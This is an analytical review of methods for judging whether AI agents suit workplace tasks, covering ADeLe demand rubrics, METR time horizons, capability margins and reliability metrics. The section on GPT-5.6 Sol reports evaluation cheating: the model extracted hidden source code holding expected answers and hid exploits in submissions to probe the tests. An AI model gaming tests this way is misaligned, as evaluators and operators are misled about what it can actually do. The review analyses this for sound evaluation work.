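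GPT-4o rated each item on one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a level. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. After removing items with doubtful answers, unclear wording or results that automatic graders disagreed on, Zhou and colleagues had 16,108 left. Each has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. Zhou and colleagues call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

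#### Whether raters agree

To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each rubric, with three people rating each item. They then discussed the items where they differed by two levels or more. Before the discussion, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and knowledge of natural sciences. In one passage, Zhou and colleagues describe the same range as rank correlations, which can be high even when one rater always scores a level above the other. All five raters co-wrote the study, so they probably understood the rubrics better than an outsider would.

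A later project found that some rubrics of this kind do not produce consistent ratings. For *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Zhou's, wrote a different set of 18 rubrics and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash apply them to about 19,500 items. The rank correlation between the two models' ratings ran from 0.38 to 0.81 on 16 rubrics but was at most 0.09 on the other two, which the team dropped. One covered attention and inhibitory control, and the other covered prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Agents need both, for example to ignore an irrelevant document or to come back to a half-finished refund.

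#### From success curves to ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the whole collection. For each model and each dimension, they plotted the share of correct answers at each demand level. A model may fail a level-2 logic item because it also requires level-5 chemistry, so at each level *l* they kept only the items with no other demand above *l*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the points and defined the model's ability on that dimension as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The model's 18 abilities form its ability profile.

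Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It correctly answered 62% of the items used to estimate that ability. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items to the test would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability would stay the same because the success rate at each level would not change. The calculation also uses no other model's results. Because a model with an ability of 4.3 fails about half the items at that level, an operator who needs dependable work has to look for an ability well above the task's demand.

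The scale is weak at the top because the collection has few items at level 5. The best models still answered many of those correctly, so some of their estimated abilities are above 5, where the collection has no items to test them. The curve reaches 50% at those levels partly because Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of all items correctly, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. Measuring them would require harder items and higher levels. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items rated 5+ on the first.

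The profiles are still more informative than a benchmark's name. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, quantitative problems and picking out relevant information. The same ratings show that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other dimensions. An operator who picked an agent by its score on those questions might be choosing it for its general knowledge.

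### The weakest dimension

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system whose levels on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0).

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The average difference is +1, so the system would seem good enough if judged by an overall score. Zhou and colleagues predict failure, because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system only has level 2. Its surplus in other abilities doesn't make up for this, just as expert knowledge of contract law doesn't help a translator who can't read Japanese with a Japanese contract. Eide and Holt apply the same reasoning to healthcare robots, which they say must meet the requirement on every critical dimension.

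The reasoning fails when one ability can replace another. Someone can recognise a friend by face or by voice, and needs only one of the two. How far real test items behave like the contract and how far like the friend is an empirical question, and Zhou and colleagues tested it with a simple formula. They turn each difference between ability and demand into a probability *p*, using the Rasch curve, and combine the probabilities with a generalised mean:

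*S* = ((*p*₁ʳ + *p*₂ʳ + … + *p*ₙʳ) / *n*)^(1/*r*)

When *r* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* falls, low values count for more, and for very negative *r* the result approaches the smallest *p*. In the example, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, their geometric mean (*r* = 0) is 52%, and the smallest is 12%, so the confident prediction of failure depends on applying the rule strictly.

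The test results support a softer rule. Zhou and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each version ranks items. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The version with *r* = 0.25 had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.738 for the geometric mean. They report no results for the strict minimum. The formula also includes a term for lucky guesses, which muddies the comparison. That term is close to zero for open-ended questions, which lowers the scores the stricter versions give them whatever the model's abilities.

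Prunty and colleagues also use a softened weakest-link rule. They chose its strictness by simulating 20 artificial systems with known abilities and checking how well their method recovered those abilities. The simulation assumed the same rule as the method, so it cannot show whether real tasks work that way. A shortfall on one dimension gives an operator good reason to test the agent on that kind of work before deployment, but it doesn't prove that the agent will fail.

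### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues made their best predictions without using the ability profiles. For each language model, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether that model would answer correctly. They compared it with a forest given only an embedding, a numerical summary of the item's words, and with a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) fine-tuned on the full text. They tested all three on familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it.

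The table gives the AUROC for each, then the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839; 1.1 points | 0.810; 2.2 points | 0.747; 3.7 points |
| Word embeddings | 0.805; 3.2 points | 0.740; 4.7 points | 0.480; 11.4 points |
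| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840; 4.3 points | 0.788; 7.5 points | 0.692; 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, predictors that use the ratings rank items no better than the fine-tuned model does, though their probabilities are more accurate. They train in four seconds per model, while the fine-tuned model takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. Their main advantage is on new material. The last column is the closest to an operator's situation, since a new workplace resembles a new benchmark more than a familiar task, and the predictions in that column are useful but far from dependable. The drop from familiar tasks occurs mainly in models trained to reason at length. AUROC falls from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, which is one of these models, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, which is not. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the data, especially the lack of very hard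 items.

Much of the predictive power comes from features that have little to do with ability. The forest still reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks using only atypicality, volume and unguessability. It reached 0.742 on new benchmarks using the six most informative dimensions, almost the same as with all 19. An operator who only wanted predictions could use far fewer rubrics, though a short list might leave out an ability that a particular job requires.

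The proposal to match agents to settings relies on subtracting demand from ability, a simpler calculation that predicted success less well than the forest did. The best version of the formula in the previous section had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 10.6 points, compared with 0.839 and 1.1 points for the forest on familiar tasks. This is decent evidence that demand ratings contain information about success, but there is much weaker evidence that an operator can estimate a success rate by comparing two profiles.

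### Later versions and use in workplaces

*Nature* published the study in 2026, but the figures above are from the March 2025 preprint. In May 2026, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still offered the first version of the collection on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, where it invites others to add levels and dimensions.

Bean and colleagues, at Thomson Reuters and Oxford, used the rubrics to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of its items. They had GPT-4o rate the items on 16 of the dimensions, then used the ratings to choose a varied sample. Their predictions were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points using 0.25% of the items on a public leaderboard, and by 2.9 points using 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The ratings were therefore useful to an outside team, but predicting an average is easier than predicting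 success on a single item, because errors on individual items partly cancel out.

The study by Prunty and colleagues is closer to a deployment decision. They profiled six models and asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work. For each of five activities, each employee chose five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The points measure how important a capability is, not how much of it the activity demands. Language ability is important both for confirming a refund and for drafting a treaty, but the treaty requires much more of it. The scores can therefore rank models for a job, but they cannot show whether any of the models is good enough. The ranking also hardly varied across activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18.

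Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate the work itself with the same rubrics as the test items. They judged this impractical because employees would have to rate many individual tasks, and most roles have no ready collection of tasks for a language model to rate. Deployments A and B may be exceptions, because their operators presumably keep old enquiries and emails and could have a language model rate a few hundred of them. C's operator could do the same with past change requests.

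Their simulations also suggest that some dependence on a population remains. When they fitted each artificial system separately, they recovered its relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values, but hardly recovered its overall level (0.12). Fitting all the systems together with one shared baseline raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. This matters because whether an agent is good enough for a job depends on its overall level. Zhou and colleagues read levels directly from the success curves, so the problem may not affect them in the same way.

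### Extending the scales to agents

The items in ADeLe are text questions with one checkable answer. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with several valid answers because automatic graders handle them unreliably, and they acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or decisions that adapt to events. Most agent work, such as fixing a bug or answering a complaint, has several valid outcomes. The profiles by Prunty and colleagues describe models without tools, but tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, a program can keep track of background events that the model would otherwise have to remember.

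*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies IRT to coding agents and finds that an agent's ability is simply the sum of two parts:

ability of the agent = ability of the model + ability of the scaffold

If this holds generally, assessors could describe all 100 combinations of ten models and ten scaffolds with 20 numbers, which would save a lot of testing. However, the study covers only coding, and a new model or scaffold has no ability value until someone tests it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also varies model and scaffold separately on a fixed set of tasks, and this design could test whether the sum holds outside coding.

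*Agent psychometrics* also predicts the difficulty of tasks that no agent has attempted. The state of the code repository, the tests and the reference solution all improve the prediction when added to the written request. Before work starts, an operator can inspect the repository and perhaps the tests, but the solution does not exist yet.

#### Dimensions to add

Studies of how agents fail suggest which rubrics are missing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a hierarchy that researchers derived from the failures of twelve models on 150 agent tasks. Its levels are tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness (staying tied to the task at hand) and common-sense reasoning. Lassiter and Bent use similar levels, and add a scale of task complexity for deciding how finely an agent should divide up its work. These hierarchies place an agent on a ladder. A rubric would instead have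 to grade how much of each ability a task requires, as in this sketch based on deployments B and C:

| Dimension | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Look up one order by its number | Combine several tools that use different names for the same customer |
| Planning | Find an order, then refund it | Change code and database in a sequence that never leaves them inconsistent |
| Tracking changes | Nothing else changes during the job | New orders arrive while the agent alters the order table |
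| Recovery | A failed command returns a clear error | A command reports success but has changed only half the records |
| Staying on task | Five steps with little to read | A hundred steps with long, mostly irrelevant logs |
| Filling gaps in instructions | The request states every detail | The request omits something that any employee would know |

Nobody has shown that raters would agree on these levels. Raters may disagree about tracking changes and staying on task, because these resemble attention and prospective memory, whose rubrics failed.

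Some important traits do not fit a scale of this kind because more of them is not always better. Prunty and colleagues mention risk tolerance, persistence and responses to ambiguity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the ADeLe ratings in work on measuring such propensities. An agent is useless if it asks for permission at every step and dangerous if it never asks, so assessors would need to define an acceptable range instead of a minimum.

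Rating an agent's task is also harder than rating a question, because the demand depends partly on the environment, which the rater would have to see as well as the request. "Remove the duplicate customers" may be level 1 for planning in a tidy database and level 4 in one where other systems refer to the duplicates. An agent can also make its own task harder, unlike someone answering an exam question. If it deletes the wrong table in its third step, the rest of the job requires far more skill at recovery than any rating of the original request would indicate. Assessors could rate the route a competent agent would take, and test recovery separately by starting the agent in an environment they have already damaged.

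## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

Rating an agent's tasks on eighteen or more scales takes a lot of work, and raters may disagree on the scales that matter most for agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses a single scale, the time a human expert takes to do the task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete with a stated probability. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but the time horizon counts only human working time.

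METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the choice to measure task difficulty by human working time. Agents at the time seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a few seconds to projects that take more than a day, and a program can check the results. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempt each task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts,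 so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

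P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with an added slope. The agent's ability is log *h*, the task's difficulty is log *t*, and the difference between them is a capability margin. Because the scale is logarithmic, lengthening a task from one hour to two reduces the agent's odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

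When *t* = *h*, the formula gives 50%. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is

*t* = *h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is *h* (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for GPT-5 in August 2025, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Together they imply a β of about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 94% of five-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. An operator who needed success four times in five would have had to keep GPT-5 to tasks less than a fifth as long as its headline horizon. (METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks.)

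These are averages, and success rates vary a lot between tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator can use the horizon to estimate roughly how many two-hour jobs will fail, but not to predict which ones.

### The update of November 2026

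By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Its suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and none took over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

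METR published new results on 20 November 2026, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

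At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold in a year. A horizon measured six months ago may therefore be about a third of the best current model's horizon. This is a problem for any deployment rule that sets a fixed number of hours.

The estimate of "about a work week" is probably also imprecise, since earlier estimates had wide confidence intervals. On the previous suite, METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because a model that solves most of the hardest tasks leaves little evidence of where it would start to fail.

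METR has had to use other evidence for some of the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound on the model's capability. METR (2026) judged the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, relying mainly on one demanding machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, the developer.

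### How much the estimate depends on method

A single task can change a very capable model's estimated time horizon by hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR later found that excluding the tasks it had made public lowered the estimate for the same model from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

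The 50% horizon also depends on the slope of the fitted curve, so better results on short tasks can lower it. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model appeared to succeed on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. An operator comparing two agents by their 50% horizons could therefore prefer the one that makes more mistakes on easy work.

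The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In a noisy set, the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, which makes the strongest agents look more capable than they are. METR suggests that correcting for this might lower those agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it considers anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction possible.

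Counting only successful human attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in an hour, the task counts as a one-hour task, even though most professionals would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem that affects the capability margin. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it does over most of the range but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* claims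 more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps.

Eide and Holt did not subtract ratings of healthcare robots, also because of unequal steps between ratings. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, the flat stretch, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for agents, covers the time that many routine office jobs take. If a clerk takes five minutes to approve a refund and twenty to check a disputed one, the disputed refund is noticeably harder by METR's formula, but the reanalysis suggests that the time difference barely helps predict which one an agent will get wrong. These results come from software tasks, so for refunds the flat stretch could cover a different range of times or not exist.

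### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face.

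METR's estimate of the model's horizon depends almost entirely on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

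None of the three treatments cleanly measures ability. An agent that copies the answer might have been able to work it out, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate what the agent can do. Counting it as a success measures how often the agent satisfies the checking program rather than how often it can solve the task.

For an operator, though, METR's standard treatment is the most useful, because if the coding agent in deployment C makes a failing test pass by recognising the test, the customers' orders are still wrong. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so an operator who words instructions differently may get a different rate.

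METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

### Other fields, messier work and judgment

A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons themselves differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an agent has a 10-hour horizon in software, a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter in another domain would be 36 seconds.

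Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Code that passes its tests may still be badly documented or unfit to merge into a larger project.

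The November update tests this more directly, with tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the evaluations clearly useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A likely reason is that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results and works best when a program can check those results quickly. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise. Consistent with this explanation, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics.

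*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

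Those ratios are probably not a good measure of the gap between tests and work. METR had not measured the horizons in the comparison. Naam's figures come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into human time, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. Critics have also pointed out that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, the errors would have to be large to account for a 33-fold gap, and METR's own findings on messy work also suggest that a gap exists.

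### Whose working time?

The most basic objection to the measure is that human time depends on the person as well as the task. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. It says that professionals who do equivalent work every day would probably be faster. If METR timed those professionals instead, the measured task lengths would fall and every agent's horizon would shrink, even though the agents were the same. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

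The difficulty of a task also differs between people and machines. An experienced clerk can tell in a moment that a customer's polite email is really a furious one. Comparing two contracts of a thousand pages each, word for word, takes a person days but takes a simple program less than a second. Zhou and colleagues use human working time (volume) as only one of 18 scales, while METR uses it as its only scale.

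METR deals with part of this problem by requiring a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The contract comparison would not qualify as a long task either. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and the next step depends on everything tried so far.

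METR describes the time horizon as a way to express AI capability in human terms. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of a professional's normal work or automate all jobs. METR gives priority to testing models when the results will inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI.

Many errors in estimates of human time cancel out when tracking progress. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the time it takes horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested. Errors in the time estimates do matter to an operator deciding whether to deploy an agent, because that decision depends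 on the actual length of the horizon.

### Using a horizon in an unfamiliar environment

Human time is often available before any agent starts work, whereas a step count has to be taken from an agent's record. An archive may have timesheets, and a customer-service department usually knows how long its staff spend on each email.

Human working time may overstate an agent's margin in deployment B, because refunds involve customers who write again halfway through and parcels that turn up after a complaint, and METR's self-contained tasks contain little of this. If a refund takes five minutes, an agent with a horizon of a week appears to have an enormous margin, and the formula predicts almost certain success. Yet even on METR's tasks, agents sometimes fail at things that should be very easy.

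In Deployment A, an enquiry might take a new employee three hours but the archivist only forty minutes, because the archivist remembers where the letters are. METR would measure something closer to three hours, but the timesheets would record forty minutes, so the operator would overestimate the agent's margin. Deployment C's coding work is the most similar to METR's tasks, except that it involves a live database.

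An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring a local horizon. This means collecting past jobs, timing people who know as little about them as the agent will, running the agent on copies of the jobs, and fitting the same curve. The result would be imprecise, since METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction even with 228 tasks. With fifty jobs, the operator might do better to measure the agent's success rate on the kinds of work it will receive, and use the curve only to estimate how that rate changes as jobs get longer.

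Without local tests, a published horizon is more useful for ruling agents out than for approving them. An agent that reliably completes tasks only up to 25 minutes long under METR's tidy conditions is a poor candidate for three-hour archive enquiries with missing letters and vague questions. This inference could be wrong in a field where agents are stronger than they are in software.

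## Capability margins and reliability

An operator can estimate an agent's ability and the demands of the work from ability profiles or human working time, but still has to decide how far the ability must exceed the demands. If the two are equal, the agent fails half the time. The proposal's third premise is that reliability rises with the gap in a way the operator can predict.

### The margin needed for a target success rate

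If θ is the agent's ability level and *d* is the task's demand level, the capability margin is

*m* = θ − *d*

The usual success model is the Rasch curve with a slope *a*, which sets how quickly success rises as the margin grows:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*·*m*))

To find the margin for a target success rate *p*, set P equal to *p*. Rearranging gives e^(−*a*·*m*) = (1 − *p*)/*p*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

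*m* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *a*

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. A target of 80% therefore requires a margin of 1.39/*a*, and a target of 99% requires 4.60/*a*, or 3.3 times as much. Going from 99% to 99.9% requires another 2.3/*a*, and no margin is large enough for 100%.

On METR's scale, an agent's ability and a task's demand are both logarithms of time, so the margin between them can be counted in halvings. A task half as long as the agent's 50% horizon has a margin of one halving, and a task a quarter as long has a margin of two. Getting from the 50% horizon down to the 99% horizon takes about 3.3 times as many halvings as getting down to the 80% horizon.

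For GPT-5, tdo gave a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of 5.5, or about 2.5 halvings. The 99% horizon should then be about 8.1 halvings below 137 minutes, or 29 seconds.

The table extends this to other targets. Its last column shows the 50% horizon an agent would need to meet each target on three-hour tasks, if its slope matched GPT-5's.

| Target success rate | Margin in halvings | Longest task for GPT-5 | 50% horizon needed for three-hour tasks |
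|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 137 minutes | 3 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 | 25 minutes | 16 hours |
| 90% | 3.9 | 9 minutes | 44 hours |
| 95% | 5.2 | 4 minutes | 111 hours |
| 99% | 8.1 | 29 seconds | 840 hours |
| 99.9% | 12.2 | 2 seconds | 14,400 hours |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a working week would succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks. To succeed on 99% of them, it would need a 50% success rate on tasks that take 21 working weeks, and to succeed on 99.9%, the same rate on tasks that take about seven years.

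### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

The same calculation gives the strange result that Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from early 2026, is dependable only on shorter tasks than GPT-5 is, even though its 50% horizon is five times as long. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and other figures in the same analysis imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, the 99% horizon is about 19 seconds.

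The low 99% horizon probably has more to do with the fitted curve than with the model. A few failures on very short tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the horizon. When METR altered the data to remove those failures, the resulting horizons implied a 99% horizon of about four minutes, more than ten times the original figure.

Small errors in the published figures can also greatly change the 99% horizon. If GPT-5's 80% horizon were 20 minutes instead of 25, the 99% horizon would fall from 29 seconds to 14, and if it were 30 minutes, the 99% horizon would rise to 54 seconds.

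A more basic question is whether each model should have its own slope. If all models share one slope, the 99% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so a model with a longer 50% horizon also has a longer 99% horizon. With GPT-5's slope, Opus 4.6 would have a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes instead of 19 seconds. The evidence favours a shared slope. METR found that it predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did, and Nguyen and Fithian found it better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. But these comparisons cover tasks of all lengths, so they may be weak evidence about success rates close to 100%.

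The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes adds to the uncertainty because it covers nearly half of the halvings in task length between 137 minutes and 29 seconds. By their analysis, an operator who cut GPT-5's tasks from 30 minutes to 2 would gain much less reliability than the formula predicts.

METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they require many very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. The results would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent will appear to succeed only 99% of the time. METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%, because those two trends are so alike.

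### Failures that a larger margin does not remove

The formula assumes that a large enough margin can bring an agent as close to 100% as the operator likes. METR tried a version with a ceiling *c* below 100%:

P = *c* / (1 + e^(−*a*·*m*))

With a ceiling *c* on reliability, the required margin is *m* = ln(*p* / (*c* − *p*)) / *a*, which exists only if the target *p* is below *c*. METR set *c* at 99.5%, after research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once per 100 to 200 attempts. That ceiling raises the margin required for a 99% target from 4.6/*a* to 5.3/*a*, and no margin is enough for 99.9%. An operator who needed 99.9% would have to add a safeguard outside the agent, such as having someone check the output.

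We cannot tell from METR's data whether such a ceiling exists. The versions with and without it predicted unseen tasks about equally well, as expected, since they differ by only half a percentage point on easy work.

In an older study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They found no range of easy tasks on which the models were free of error. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better on average, but they more often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had often declined to answer. People checking the answers frequently missed errors on the difficult questions.

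Those models are long out of date, but METR found in 2026 that newer ones still occasionally failed tasks that should be very easy. An operator who judges a task's demands by how easy it looks could therefore overestimate the capability margin.

Even an agent with a large capability margin can also fail after a small change in the setting. For example, one unnecessary tool made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fail most of the easy questions that Paturi and colleagues gave it.

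### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers treat success rate as only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, found four concerns common to all of them, and turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome; whether they use the same mix of actions; whether the actions come in the same order; whether cost and time stay steady |
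| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures; changes in data formats and tool interfaces; rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures; a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent stays within its constraints; how severe the violations are when it does not |

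The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Outcome consistency is the easiest metric to confuse with accuracy. The researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

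Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time across ten kinds of task. The first always succeeds at six and always fails at the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in 60% of runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. The operator can give the first agent the six tasks it handles and leave the other four to people, but can't depend on the second agent for any task.

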